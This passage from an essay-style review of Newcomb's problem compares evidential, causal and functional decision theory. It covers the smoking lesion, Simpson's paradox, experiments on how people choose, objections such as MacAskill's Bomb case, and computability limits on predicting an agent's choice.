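These cases violate condition (k), under which nothing you know should move your estimate away from R. But EDT still recommends one box in all of them, because the predictor's average accuracy across the two choices is always above 0.5005. In the most lopsided case Neal tabulates, you should expect the predictor to be right with probability 0.769 if you one-box and only 0.287 if you two-box, which averages 0.528. So EDT and CDT can still conflict when condition (k) fails. Real people, however, know far more about themselves than these models allow for. Neal grants that you might think of an unusually clever argument for taking both boxes and doubt that the predictor had foreseen it. The predictor can reduce such doubts by keeping its categories secret.

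### The smoking lesion

Neal's case for taking both boxes starts from a problem people agree on. In it, smoking does not cause cancer, but some people have a lesion that tends to cause both cancer and smoking. Susan enjoys smoking but cares much more about avoiding cancer. The philosopher Arif Ahmed, a leading defender of EDT, says it seems clear that Susan should smoke, and Neal knows of nobody who disagrees.

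Sjölander points out that statisticians call this confounding. Smokers get cancer more often, but stopping someone from smoking would not make them healthier. CDT therefore recommends smoking. A simple application of EDT recommends abstaining, because people who abstain are less likely to get cancer.

Defenders of EDT usually reply with the tickle defence. If the lesion makes people smoke by giving them a craving, or "tickle", Susan can notice the craving before she decides. The craving is evidence that she has the lesion. Once she has taken it into account, smoking gives her no further evidence about the lesion, so EDT also recommends smoking. Learning your group has the same effect in Newcomb's problem.

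The defence does not apply when the predictor keeps you from knowing which group you are in. Participants in Newcomb's problem all want money and believe the same rules, so one-boxers and two-boxers must differ in how they reason. Neal therefore imagines a different lesion, which affects the rule people use to make decisions. Everyone craves cigarettes and knows that smoking is harmless, but people with the lesion tend to reason as CDT recommends, and so they smoke. The craving is no longer evidence of the lesion, and deciding to smoke is itself bad news because it suggests that you have the lesion. Neal thinks you should smoke anyway.

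Ahmed thinks it absurd that a lesion could work like this, because a realistic lesion would also increase smoking among people who had never heard of the correlation with cancer. It could not do that through their decision rule, since CDT and EDT give those people the same advice. Neal replies that we can imagine a population in which everybody has heard of it. The philosopher Ellery Eells objected instead that a lesion could not change which rule a rational person uses. Neal answers that careful people have disagreed for decades about the right rule, so many of them must be making a mistake.

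These replies show that the case is possible, but Neal needs more than that, because an evidentialist can agree and still say that you should abstain. They can explain the common intuition that Susan should smoke by appealing to the tickle, which is missing here. Neal suspects that the tickle defence is an afterthought and that people advise Susan to smoke because they think causally. That is a plausible account of how people think, but they can reach the right answer about Susan for a reason that does not extend to other cases.

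### The impersonal Newcomb problem

Neal next considers a version of the problem in which the predictor estimates what fraction of a population would one-box and makes the same prediction for everyone, rather than predicting each person's choice separately. It fills everyone's opaque box if most would take one box, and leaves them all empty if most would take both. You learn a number R, say 0.8, and know that the fraction of one-boxers is either 0.8 or 0.2, but not which. So that people won't know which it is, Neal suggests choosing a population such as Canadians who bought a can of tomato soup in the past week.

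The prediction is right about everyone in the majority and wrong about everyone else. Your own choice is still evidence about it. Suppose you start out thinking that 0.8 and 0.2 are equally likely, and you consider yourself typical, so that if 80% of people one-box, your own chance of one-boxing is 0.8. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the box is full, given that you take one, is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

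The same calculation gives a probability of 0.8 that the box is empty if you take both. EDT therefore values one-boxing at $800,000 and two-boxing at $201,000, as it would with a personal prediction of that accuracy. CDT still recommends taking both boxes.

In the impersonal problem, two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers from the same population, because everyone's opaque box has the same contents. One-boxers therefore can't use their usual taunt, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" One-boxers expect to be rich and two-boxers expect to be poor only because each takes their own choice as a sign of what the majority does. Neal hopes that anyone who sees this will take both boxes here, and then do the same when the predictor uses several categories.

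However, the taunt works again if you compare people from many populations. Suppose the predictor plays the game in a thousand towns, and the fraction of one-boxers is 0.8 in half of them and 0.2 in the rest. Four out of five one-boxers then live in towns with full boxes, and four out of five two-boxers live in towns with empty ones. Across all the towns, one-boxers average $800,000 and two-boxers $201,000, even though two-boxers get $1,000 more than the one-boxers in their own town.

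The same thing happens with the two groups in the category example. These are the average winnings, to the nearest thousand dollars:

| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | $139,000 | $140,000 |
| Group 2 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Everyone | $770,000 | $231,000 |

Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. One-boxers are richer overall because most of them are in the group for which the predictor always fills the box. A causalist looks at the first two rows, because your choice does not change which group you are in. An evidentialist looks at the last row, because you do not know your group and your choice is evidence about it.

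### The evidential reply

An evidentialist can accept everything Neal says about causes. You should expect $770,000 if you take one box and $231,000 if you take both. These expectations are correct given everything you know, whether the predictor used a brain scan or your library record. Susan's case doesn't refute this, because she can learn from her craving everything she could learn from her choice. In Newcomb's problem, condition (k) guarantees that nothing you know makes your choice redundant as evidence. On this view, the case of a lesion that affects desires is a poor guide to Newcomb's problem because it lacks this feature, which is what makes the problem hard.

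The philosopher Terence Horgan defended one-boxing by arguing that, before you have any idea which act you will choose, you already know the prediction will very probably match it. You can therefore give little weight to the two outcomes in which the predictor is wrong, which leaves a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,000. The dominance argument gives those unlikely outcomes as much weight as the others. Horgan did not think this refuted two-boxers, and he came to see the problem as a real conflict between two principles of practical rationality.

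Ahmed and the philosopher Huw Price turned the taunt about riches into an argument. They say that one-boxers foreseeably do better on average, so CDT commits its followers to the foreseeably worse option. Causalists reply that one-boxers were offered better boxes, and that each of them could have had another $1,000 by taking both.

Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, attacks the argument in a different way, with a game in which EDT does worse. A fair coin lands, and you see it but a demon does not. You announce "Up" or "Down", and the demon, who has accurately predicted your strategy, then guesses how the coin landed. Your payoffs are:

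| | Demon guesses right | Demon guesses wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, you announce Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, you announce Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, you announce Up | 28 | 40 |
| Tails, you announce Down | 44 | 0 |

Everyone should announce Up on heads. On tails, a follower of EDT expects 44 from announcing Down, because the demon will have foreseen it and will guess tails. They expect an average of only 34 from announcing Up, because the demon will have foreseen that too, will learn nothing from the announcement and will guess at random. So they announce Down, but their announcement then always reveals how the coin landed, and they average 42 over the whole game. A version of CDT developed by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow recommends Up on tails as well. The demon then always has to guess at random, and the average is 127.

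Most of that advantage comes from the 400 that the chooser sometimes wins on heads, which is irrelevant to the choice on tails under either theory. If that prize were less than 60, followers of EDT would win more on average. Weatherson concludes that defenders of EDT cannot consistently appeal to average winnings, but stresses that this does not show EDT to be false.

Ian Wells earlier described another game in which EDT does worse, because its followers pay to restrict their own later choice. Ahmed objected that the comparison was unfair, since followers of the two theories had different beliefs about what they would do later. Weatherson replies that one-boxers and two-boxers in Newcomb's problem also have different beliefs, about what is in the box, so if different beliefs make a comparison unfair, the original taunt is unfair too.

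I think this weakens only the taunt. An evidentialist can stop comparing track records and still say that you should choose the option you expect to turn out best, given that you choose it.

### Paying for a gene test

In *A resource-bounded agent addresses the newcomb problem* (2010), the philosopher John Pollock argues that thinking about how the predictor works supports a form of CDT. In his example, as Neal describes it, you learn that the predictor relies on a gene with two variants, one common among one-boxers and the other among two-boxers, and fills the box only for people with the one-box variant. You can take a genetic test before you choose. Pollock says you should obviously take both boxes whichever variant the test shows. He concludes that you should also take both boxes without the test, and that you should not pay $500 for the test.

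Pollock relies on the sure-thing principle, which says that if you would prefer an act whatever you learned, you should prefer it now. Everyone agrees that the principle has limits. A student could reason that studying is a waste of time whether she is going to pass or fail, and conclude that she shouldn't study. This reasoning is bad because whether she passes is not independent of whether she studies. A causalist rejects it because studying helps her to pass, while for an evidentialist it is enough that studying makes passing more probable. In Newcomb's problem, taking only the opaque box makes it more probable that the box is full but doesn't help to fill it, so the two sides disagree about whether the principle applies.

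Ahmed's reply to Pollock follows from this. Before the test, your choice is a symptom of what is in the box. After the test it no longer is, so you face a different problem and can rationally give a different answer. Ahmed says it would "beg the question against EDT" to assume that this change is irrelevant unless you have also learned something about causes.

It is less clear whether a follower of EDT would pay for the test. Suppose the two variants are equally common and one-boxers have a 90% chance of carrying the one-box variant. If you skip the test and take one box, you expect $900,000. If you take the test, you will take both boxes whatever the result. If wanting the test is no evidence of which variant you have, you then have a 50% chance of getting the $1,000,000, and you expect $501,000 minus the $500 fee. A follower of EDT would therefore refuse the test, even if it were free.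 But if only people inclined to one-box would want the test, asking for it might be as good a sign as one-boxing is. In that case, you expect $901,000 minus the fee, and a follower of EDT would pay.

Neal considers a test for the lesion that affects decision rules. He says that EDT seems to recommend paying for the test and then smoking regardless of the result, which he calls clearly irrational. Refusing free information that would lead you to take an extra $1,000 may seem just as odd. But an evidentialist can reply in both cases that the decision about the test is also evidence. Pollock's example therefore shows what someone who accepts EDT must be willing to do, and it will persuade people against EDT only if they were not already willing to do it.

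Neal thinks single-gene stories mislead people because real causes would be so complicated. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, where a predictor might be 80% accurate using church membership, library loans or bowling scores. You could not list all the ways your choice might share a cause with the prediction. If you could, Neal thinks you would see that taking both boxes was best in every case.

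### How people choose in experiments

In Shafir and Tversky's 1992 experiment with a fictitious prediction program, 65% of participants took only one box. The experimenters had told them that the program had put 250 points in that box for 92% of one-boxers and 17% of two-boxers. The other box always held 20 points. Under EDT, one-boxing is worth 230 points at those rates and two-boxing 62.5, so most participants made the choice that EDT recommends.

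The psychologists' paper, *Thinking through uncertainty*, treats one-boxing as a failure to think through each possibility in turn, not as a sign that the participants were following EDT. The psychologists had seen something similar in the prisoner's dilemma, where many people competed if they knew the other player's choice, whichever it was, but cooperated if they did not. They called this quasi-magical thinking, in which people act as if they could influence an outcome without believing that they can. An evidentialist could call this behaviour sensible, since a choice made without knowing what the other player did can be evidence of it.

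Neal lists several reasons to be careful with the result. The stakes were only around a dollar, and participants answered dozens of questions in about 40 minutes, which left little time for thought. Ahmed suggests they may have believed the program was detecting their initial inclinations. If so, they already knew the relevant evidence, and EDT would have recommended both boxes. Neal sees little reason to think they believed this. Shafir and Tversky found that a simple rule applied to the earlier answers would have predicted about 70% of the choices correctly. They derived the rule from those same 40 people, so it would probably do worse with others.

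Two later experiments suggest that people's answers depend heavily on how the predictor is described. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports that 84.8% of 99 people gave the one-boxing answer when the story did not explain how the predictor worked. In the second experiment, the story added that a machine collected information about contestants before the show and used it to predict their choices. Only 33.7% of 92 people gave the one-boxing answer, although the machine had made two million predictions without a mistake.

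Understanding that the prediction is statistical may not be why people two-boxed in the second experiment, because that experiment also differed from the first in other ways. Its participants came from a different website and had to work out the payoffs for all four outcomes, whereas those in the first were asked only about the two in which the predictor was right. The researchers think the payoff questions made the bigger difference, because they emphasized that the money was already either there or not. They also excluded over 70% of the people they recruited for each experiment, mostly leaving those who had passed every comprehension check, and nobody played for the money in the story.

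Two-boxers in these experiments did not reason quite like causal decision theorists. A causal decision theorist who takes both boxes should still be pleased to learn that they had taken only one, because they would then probably be rich. But when the researchers asked people to imagine waking up with no memory of their choice, 56 of the 61 two-boxers in the second experiment said they would prefer to learn that they had taken the thousand dollars.

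In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) ran studies with real money. One box held a sure $1, and the second held either $3 or nothing. They told some participants that an AI had predicted their choice, and others that a random device had set the contents of the second box. In the first study, 41% of those told about the AI took only one box, compared with 26% of those told about the random device. In the second, 42–45% did so with the AI and 15% with the random device. In a separate study using imagined situations such as a job search, 26.7% chose the equivalent of one box when an AI made the prediction, 36.6% when a human expert did, and 10.6% when nobody did.

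The AI made no real predictions, and the researchers did not say how accurate it was. Participants in the second study expected it, on average, to be right about 62% of the time. With prizes of $1 and $3, EDT recommends one box only if the accuracy is above two thirds, so the average participant who one-boxed was not following EDT either. One-boxers and two-boxers had similar beliefs about the AI's accuracy, which suggests that they differed in how they acted on those beliefs. In another study, the AI predicted two boxes in every round, so one-boxers won nothing. Even so, 30.6% of participants took one box in the fifth round.

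None of these experiments varied only the stated accuracy. But Naito and Shirado's results bear on Nozick's presumption that everybody would take both boxes at an accuracy of 0.6. More than 40% of their participants took one box, even though they believed the accuracy was close to 0.6 and had much less to gain from one-boxing than in Nozick's version.

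## The case that the predictor need only compute the same decision function

Neal's argument for one-boxing requires a predictor that creates a conscious copy of you, while the evidential argument requires only a correlation between your choice and the prediction. Functional decision theory (FDT) falls between the two. Its followers take one box if the predictor has computed the output of their decision function, even if that computation wasn't conscious.

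In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) advise you to treat your decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function that takes your beliefs and goals and returns an act. You then ask which output would have the best results, given that other things besides your body may depend on it.

### Two calculators

Suppose two calculators on opposite sides of the world are adding 6,288 and 1,048. If one displays 7,336, you can be fairly sure that the other does too, although neither affects the other and their designs may differ. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviour "subjunctively depends" on it.

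Ordinary causal dependence is a special case of dependence on a function's output. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator displays, her note also depends on the sum the calculator computes. Coincidences do not create this dependence. If that calculator and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

A predictor with an accurate model of you is like the second calculator. The model could be a computer simulation, a mental picture or notes on scratch paper. To forecast your choice, the model has to derive it from your beliefs, your goals and the rules of the game, which is what your decision function does. If you are deterministic and the model is perfect, the forecast always matches your choice. An imperfect model weakens the dependence between them, just as an occasional malfunction would weaken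 the dependence between two calculators' outputs.

### Choosing an output

CDT and FDT both evaluate an option by imagining an intervention. Write do(X = a) for setting X to a and updating only what depends on X, and V for the payoff. Then:

- CDT chooses the a that maximises E(V | do(your act = a))
- FDT chooses the a that maximises E(V | do(your function's output = a))

In Newcomb's problem, your act does not affect the prediction, so CDT holds the prediction fixed. But both depend on your decision function, so FDT changes them together. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, returning "one box" is worth $990,000 and returning "two boxes" is worth $11,000. EDT gives the same figures, but it advises against smoking in the smoking lesion problem. FDT recommends smoking, because the lesion does not involve predicting anyone's decision. To illustrate the difference between the two problems,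 Yudkowsky and Soares note that, before the prediction is made, a follower of CDT would gladly bind herself to take one box. She would not bind herself to give up smoking, because that would not protect her from cancer.

Someone who follows FDT and knows it can be 99% sure that the box is full, yet she still takes only that box. To take both, her function would have to return "two boxes", and in the world she then imagines, the predictor has foreseen this and left the box empty. When she imagines choosing differently, she imagines a good prediction of her choice changing too, without believing that her choice sends a signal into the past. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the dominance argument for two-boxing to imagining that a working calculator displays 3,159 when the answer is 7,336.

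A causal decision theorist may object that nobody can control a mathematical function. But a deterministic agent can take only one act too, and causal decision theorists still consider what would happen if it took another. Imagining a different output is therefore no more confused than imagining a different act, though this does not show which of the two you should imagine.

### Why no conscious copy is needed

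FDT, unlike Neal's argument, supports taking one box even if you are certain that you are the real person. It makes no difference whether the predictor's model has experiences or cares what you win.

The gain from one-boxing also differs between the two arguments. If you might be the simulation, the gain under CDT is $499,500 whatever the predictor's accuracy. Under FDT, your decision determines both the prediction and the act, so the gain is (2R − 1) × $1,000,000 − $1,000, where R is the accuracy. The gain is $979,000 at R = 0.99 and $199,000 at R = 0.6, but at R = 0.5 one-boxing loses $1,000. So a simulation no more accurate than a coin toss can be a reason to one-box under CDT if you might be that simulation, but not under FDT.

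This formula assumes that all the predictor's accuracy comes from computing your function. More generally, let d be the amount by which returning "one box" instead of "two boxes" would raise the probability that the opaque box is full. The gain from one-boxing is then d × $1,000,000 − $1,000, and FDT recommends one box if d is above 0.001. Even with a 90% accurate predictor, d could be zero if the accuracy came from a trait that has no more to do with your reasoning than the lesion does.

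### Predictors that never run your algorithm

MacAskill thinks most predictors would not run anything like your algorithm. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), he imagines a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to one-box and the English to two-box. Another has painted the transparent box green, knowing that green is your favourite colour and that you will struggle to leave the box behind. FDT seems to recommend taking both boxes in these cases, because neither predictor runs your algorithm. But MacAskill says the intuition for one-boxing never depended on how the predictor worked, and that FDT therefore loses much of its motivation.

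A category predictor is a harder case for FDT if it keeps its categories secret, because EDT then recommends one box. In the nationality example, EDT also recommends both boxes if you know your group and the predictor's rule.

MacAskill also objects that tiny changes in the predictor can reverse FDT's advice. Suppose a physical condition, S, makes people inclined to one-box and also causes money to appear in their opaque boxes. If S does this through a mechanism that involves no agent, FDT recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose that an agent looks at S, sees that it will make you one-box, and fills the box for that reason. FDT would presumably now recommend taking only the opaque one. Between these cases are agents who understand what they are doing only partly or hardly at all. Somewhere along that range, a minute physical difference must change the recommendation, which MacAskill finds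 very implausible.

Several commenters on the essay replied that every theory has such flips. If two hotels are equally good and cost almost the same, changing one price by a penny can change which one you choose. Abram Demski, who defends theories of this family, added that CDT's advice can also flip if you slightly adjust a coin that determines which causal structure you face.

However, the penny flips your choice only because you were already almost indifferent. Whether the same is true under FDT depends on how d changes along MacAskill's range. If d rises gradually from 0 to 0.98, the gain from one-boxing rises with it from −$1,000 to $979,000, and the advice flips at d = 0.001, where the two choices are worth almost the same. If d jumps straight from 0 to 0.98, a tiny change in the predictor raises that gain by $980,000, and MacAskill is right to find that odd. The reply therefore works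 only if subjunctive dependence comes in degrees.

Demski suggests how your reasoning might affect a prediction based on statistics about Scots. Suppose you are a Scot who two-boxes, partly because of a fairy tale that 10% of Scots read as children. If your reasoning had led you to one-box, the other readers might have one-boxed too, and the predictor's statistics would be slightly different. Demski says this may not be enough to change the prediction, but with these prizes even a small chance matters. If there is a 1% chance that those readers would change the prediction to one-boxing, d is 0.01 and the expected value of one-boxing is $9,000 higher than that of two-boxing. So degrees of dependence make the discontinuity less troubling, but they make it hard to say when a follower of FDT should take both boxes.

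### Supposing that a mathematical truth is false

If your function returns "one box", it does so by mathematical necessity. To evaluate two-boxing, you must therefore suppose that it returns "two boxes", which is impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of such suppositions. Their formula works only if you already have a diagram of what depends on your function, and they say that deriving one from observation is perhaps the theory's largest open problem.

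Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, explains why this worried him when he reviewed the paper for a philosophy journal. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a falsehood. So if FDT in fact recommends taking one box, then from the supposition that it doesn't, you could derive that the opaque box is empty, that it holds $1,000,000 and that it holds a round square. Schwarz also asks what you may hold fixed. If FDT gave a different answer to this problem, it might also give different answers to others, and you could end up choosing an act here because of what a different act would achieve in another problem.

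Yudkowsky and Soares point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. But they do not know that the conjecture is true, whereas someone who has worked out what FDT recommends knows that the alternative is impossible. Demski argued that CDT must face the same difficulty because physics is mathematics, but withdrew the argument when another commenter objected that you can define a sudden change to a physical system without supposing that any mathematics is false.

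Schwarz proposes a simpler supposition: "I am the kind of agent who chooses A" in this problem. This is an ordinary possibility, since such agents could exist. It would also avoid an odd result of supposing that FDT itself recommended something different. Schwarz illustrates that result with a man deciding whether to have children. The man knows that having them would make him miserable, but he is glad to exist, and he has reason to think his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably never have been born. FDT therefore recommends that he have them, and he has a much worse life than a follower of CDT.

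Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that FDT seems to do best in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends solely on the agent's behaviour in the dilemma at hand. They could say that this problem is unfair because the man's existence depended on his father's behaviour. But they have no formal definition of fairness, so it is hard to tell whether excluding the problem would be principled.

### The bomb in the left box

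In MacAskill's Bomb case, you are the last person in the universe and must take one of two boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death, and the right box is safe but costs $100. A long-dead predictor, which fails only once in a trillion trillion times, put the bomb there because a simulation of you took the right box, and left a note to tell you so. FDT still recommends the left box, because if your decision function returned "left", it would also have done so in the simulation, and there would be no bomb.

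MacAskill says this violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which you should take the option that brings the most if you are certain what each one will bring.

The simulation matters because it means the predictor ran your decision function. Without it, FDT might also recommend paying the $100. But MacAskill does not say what the simulated person was shown. If it was an empty left box, the simulated person would have taken that box, so a real person who finds a bomb there knows that the predictor made a mistake. FDT then also recommends the right box, because your function has received a different input from the one the predictor tested.

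The case therefore tests FDT only if the simulation also saw the bomb and the note. But suppose you would take the left box even after seeing them. Your simulation always sees a bomb, while the real you sees one only once in a trillion trillion times. If the simulation is conscious, then when you see a bomb you are almost certainly the simulation, and taking the left box saves the real person $100. A follower of CDT who cared about the real person could therefore also take the left box. MacAskill's objection to FDT would be cleaner if he specified that the predictor's model was not conscious.

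Demski defends FDT's advice by appealing to the error rate. He thinks a decision problem should include an account of how people come to face it, and that we should judge a way of choosing by its average results across everything that process could produce. People who would take the right box almost always lose $100, while people who would take the left box lose nothing, except once in a trillion trillion times. Demski compares someone who sees the bomb and complains about FDT to a gambler who loses an excellent bet and decides it was a bad one.

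MacAskill replies that you should not be bound by what you believed earlier. If you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but have since tried both and prefer hummus, you should choose hummus. Demski agrees that you should choose hummus, because the best advance plan was to choose whichever you turned out to like. Acting on your current beliefs conflicts with following the best advance plan only when how you would respond to an observation affects whether you make it.

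Another commenter suspected that the case relies on people's poor intuitions about tiny chances of horrible outcomes, and suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. If the predictor also fails 1% of the time, people who would take the left box lose an average of $10, compared with $100 for people who would take the right one. That makes FDT's advice sound more reasonable, but under FDT someone who can see the fine must still choose to lose $1,000 instead of $100.

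Schwarz objects to FDT's treatment of blackmail for the same reason. If paying $1 would save you from ruin, he thinks you should obviously pay. According to FDT, you should refuse because people who would refuse are rarely blackmailed, but Schwarz answers that "not being blackmailed isn't on the table".

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the blackmailer demands $1,000, threatens $1,000,000 of damage and targets only people it expects to pay. If it wrongly targets 0.09% of those who would refuse, refusers lose $900 on average, which is less than the $1,000 demanded, so FDT recommends refusing. If the error rate is above 0.1%, FDT recommends paying. FDT's advice therefore depends on how often the blackmailer makes mistakes, even for someone who has already received the blackmail letter.

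Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises, but he disputes the claim that followers of FDT do better. Among people already facing blackmail, those who pay do better. Followers of FDT do better only if you also count the blackmail they never face. MacAskill suggests that a causalist can accept both points by saying that paying is the rational act, even if it would be better to be someone who refuses.

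Defenders of FDT answer that Guaranteed Payoffs also implies that you should cheat the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker problem. You are dying in the desert, and a driver who is very good at detecting lies will rescue you only if you will pay her $1,000 once you reach the city. Once there, you gain nothing by paying, but many people think you should. This is some evidence against the principle, although they may just think you owe the driver the money.

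### Finding a match for your own reasoning

MacAskill's most general objection is that there is no fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that displays a minus sign exactly when ours would not. The two calculators do the same sums if a minus sign means "positive" in that country, and different sums if it means "negative".

One commenter replied that the two are isomorphic, meaning that you can translate one's answers into the other's, and that FDT needs nothing more. A 2026 reformulation of FDT turns this reply into a procedure that starts with the act CDT recommends. You look for processes in the world that match your own decision-making once you have relabelled their inputs and outputs. You might compare computer code, test both processes on many inputs, or run randomised trials to check that a supposed predictor is not just relying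 on a gene. For each likely match, you work out which choice would be best if it also fixed the matching process's output, and weight the result by your probability that the match is real. You keep the original act unless another does better.

This procedure requires no impossible suppositions, and weighting by probability lets the value of one-boxing change smoothly with the probability of a match. It recommends taking both boxes against a predictor that relies on nationality or genes, and one box against a simulator. The reformulation usually favours two boxes against a shrewd person with good instincts, but that is hard to reconcile with the weighting. One-boxing gains $999,000 if there is a match and loses $1,000 if there isn't, so it is better when the probability of a match is above 1 in 1,000. The procedure also gives the same advice as FDT in Bomb, so it will not satisfy people who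 reject FDT because of that advice.

### Between statistics and a conscious simulation

Neal doubts that FDT adds anything once you know how the predictor works. A category predictor does not model your decision. If FDT then recommends two boxes, its followers do no better than followers of CDT, and it loses the advantage Yudkowsky and Soares claim for it. If it recommends one box, the reason must be that people in the predictor's data also used your decision function, so you should imagine their past choices changing along with yours. Neal calls this "a rather extravagant hypothetical". If the predictor instead runs a conscious simulation of you, CDT already recommends one box, so FDT is superfluous. Neal leaves open whether a model could be too accurate to count as prediction by categories but not accurate enough to be conscious.

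How far-fetched the hypothetical is depends on the categories. In Neal's town of Norwegians and Italians, it is hard to believe that your neighbours would have chosen differently if you had reasoned differently. But if the category is "people who follow FDT", the people in it who chose before you were computing the same function that you are computing now. A predictor that knows what they chose can therefore learn the function's output as directly as it could by simulating you.

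A predictor could make the same forecast without data by working through the arithmetic that leads followers of FDT to take one box. It would then have computed your decision function in a few lines. Nobody would think those lines were conscious, so you could not wonder whether you were the simulation. CDT would therefore recommend taking both boxes, while FDT would recommend taking one. The theories also disagree when the chooser is a simple computer program and the predictor proves from the program's code what it will do. If functionalism is false, they disagree even about perfect simulations of people, because Neal would then take both boxes.

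This kind of prediction is less reliable for human choosers because people don't always follow their own theories. Someone who has defended one-boxing for years may still take both boxes. Neal's points about stray memories and broken pencils apply here too, so a few lines of reasoning will not give a predictor near-perfect accuracy. But FDT does not require near-perfect accuracy to recommend one-boxing. Suppose a predictor that follows your reasoning is only ten percentage points more likely to fill the box when that reasoning ends in one-boxing than when it ends in two-boxing. Under FDT, one-boxing is then worth $99,000 more than two-boxing.

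## Whether accurate prediction requires running the agent's reasoning

Neal and Aaronson recommend one-boxing because they think a near-perfect predictor must simulate you. Decision theory cannot show whether simulation is necessary. The answer depends partly on how brains reach decisions and partly on how much one program can find out about another, which several theorems in computer science address.

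### No method predicts every program

In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. *Uncomputability and free will* (Nayakar and Srikanth, 2012) applies similar reasoning to choices. Suppose a program could predict any agent's choice from a full description of the agent. Someone could then build an agent that runs this program on its own description and does the opposite of the forecast. The program would either forecast this agent's choice wrongly or never give a forecast, so it could not predict every agent.

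They also argue directly from the halting problem, using an agent that makes one choice if a given program halts and another if it runs forever. Nobody could build that agent, because it would have to solve the halting problem itself. The argument works, however, if the agent instead runs the program and takes one box as soon as it stops. If the program never stops, the agent never chooses. A predictor that could always tell whether such agents will take one box could solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

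Rice's theorem (1953) extends this to every question about what a program computes, rather than how it is written, unless the answer is the same for all programs. Whether a program will take one box is such a question, so no method can answer it correctly for every program.

These theorems concern only a single method that is right about every program, so a predictor can still be right about a particular program, or about 99% of the programs it actually encounters. *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism* (Krumm and Müller, 2021) quotes the physicist Seth Lloyd, who says that some deciders are always predictable and all are sometimes predictable, but nobody can predict every decision every time.

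The theorems also give no reason to prefer simulation to other methods. If an agent deliberates forever, a simulation of it will also run forever, so you will never learn from the simulation that the agent won't choose.

Real agents usually have a deadline for deciding, so a predictor can get an answer by simulating the agent up to that point. Lloyd argued that any general method of predicting such agents must sometimes take longer than the time they have to decide. But he measured time in steps of computation, so a predictor with a much faster computer could still finish before the agent does.

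Nayakar and Srikanth draw the much stronger conclusion that free will must come from outside physics. Their argument does not support this, because for any actual prediction program, the agent that defies it is also a program.

### Systems with no shortcut

To show that prediction requires simulation, you would have to show that particular agents have no shortcuts, so that the only way to find out what they will choose is to go through their steps. Stephen Wolfram made a claim of this kind about many natural systems. His main examples are cellular automata, rows of cells that change at each step according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. An automaton is computationally irreducible if the only way to find its state after n steps is to work through all n. According to Zwirn and Delahaye's *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011), Wolfram conjectured that most systems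 have no shortcut. He also suspected that human decisions are irreducible, and that this is why they seem free.

Wolfram did not define irreducibility exactly. Zwirn and Delahaye proposed that a function f is irreducible if every efficient program for f(n) essentially has to compute f(1) through f(n − 1) as well. Krumm and Müller (2023) point out in *Free Agency and Determinism* that it is unclear how many functions meet this definition.

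An irreducible system can still be easy to predict if you only want coarse information about it. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, grouped neighbouring cells of complex automata into larger ones and found that some of the automata became predictable at that scale. One of them was rule 110, which *Prediction* (2010) describes as a known irreducible automaton. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) says more generally that irreducibility depends on the level of description. Nobody can follow every air molecule in a room, but a simple law relates the air's pressure to its volume and temperature. The paper also attributes irreducibility to our failure to find the right variables. That is too optimistic as a general rule, because some automata, such as rule 30, seem impossible to simplify this way, as Zwirn notes in *Computational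 Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013).

A choice of boxes can be hard to predict even though it has only two possible outcomes. A cell in an automaton may also have only two possible colours, yet finding its colour at step 1,000 may take a thousand steps. Air pressure is predictable because no single molecule matters to it. A choice is similarly predictable if the person has firm reasons that no stray thought would overturn. It is more like the colour of a single cell if it depends on whether a particular memory surfaces, as in Aaronson's story about the camp counsellor.

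### Whether the predictor must contain your thoughts

Irreducibility is mainly about speed. Neal's argument needs a different claim, that the predictor must contain something very like your thinking, however long the prediction takes. Krumm and Müller call this property computational sourcehood. They imagine John, a cook who makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup on mornings when he remembers his late Canadian wife. One evening, a machine scans John and his apartment, and a computer locked in a safe works out what he will have for breakfast. If any computer that could do this would also have to go through something like John's memory of his wife, then his thoughts are the source of the decision even in the computer's calculation, whether or not it finishes before breakfast.

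Their definition uses Turing machines, which are idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes. A universal machine U can reproduce the output of any other machine T, given a description of T. Write C_T(t) for the complete state of T after t steps. U simulates T if there is a permitted translation φ, and a series of later and later times τ(0), τ(1), τ(2) and so on, such that

C_T(t) = φ(C_U(τ(t))) for every step t.

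In other words, someone watching U could use φ to read off every state of T in the right order. Krumm and Müller conjecture that every universal machine has to simulate a large class of other machines in this sense.

They show that one standard textbook design for a universal machine works like this, but they find problems with each simple way of stating the conjecture for all universal machines. The conjecture cannot hold for every T, because some machines do pointless work. For example, T might calculate an enormous prime number and then stop without printing anything, whatever its input. A universal machine could recognise T and skip the calculation, much as a predictor can prove that a program will return "one box" without running the program's test for primes.

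The choice of φ causes more trouble. If φ can be any computable function, then a clock that does nothing but count steps simulates every machine, because φ can read the number on the clock and run T for that many steps itself. Requiring φ to be fast does not solve this. Requiring it to be simple creates the opposite problem. A universal machine could work through all of T's steps but keep nearly all of T's state encrypted, so that no simple translation could read it. (Krumm and Müller argue for this last point informally, and it depends on three assumptions.)

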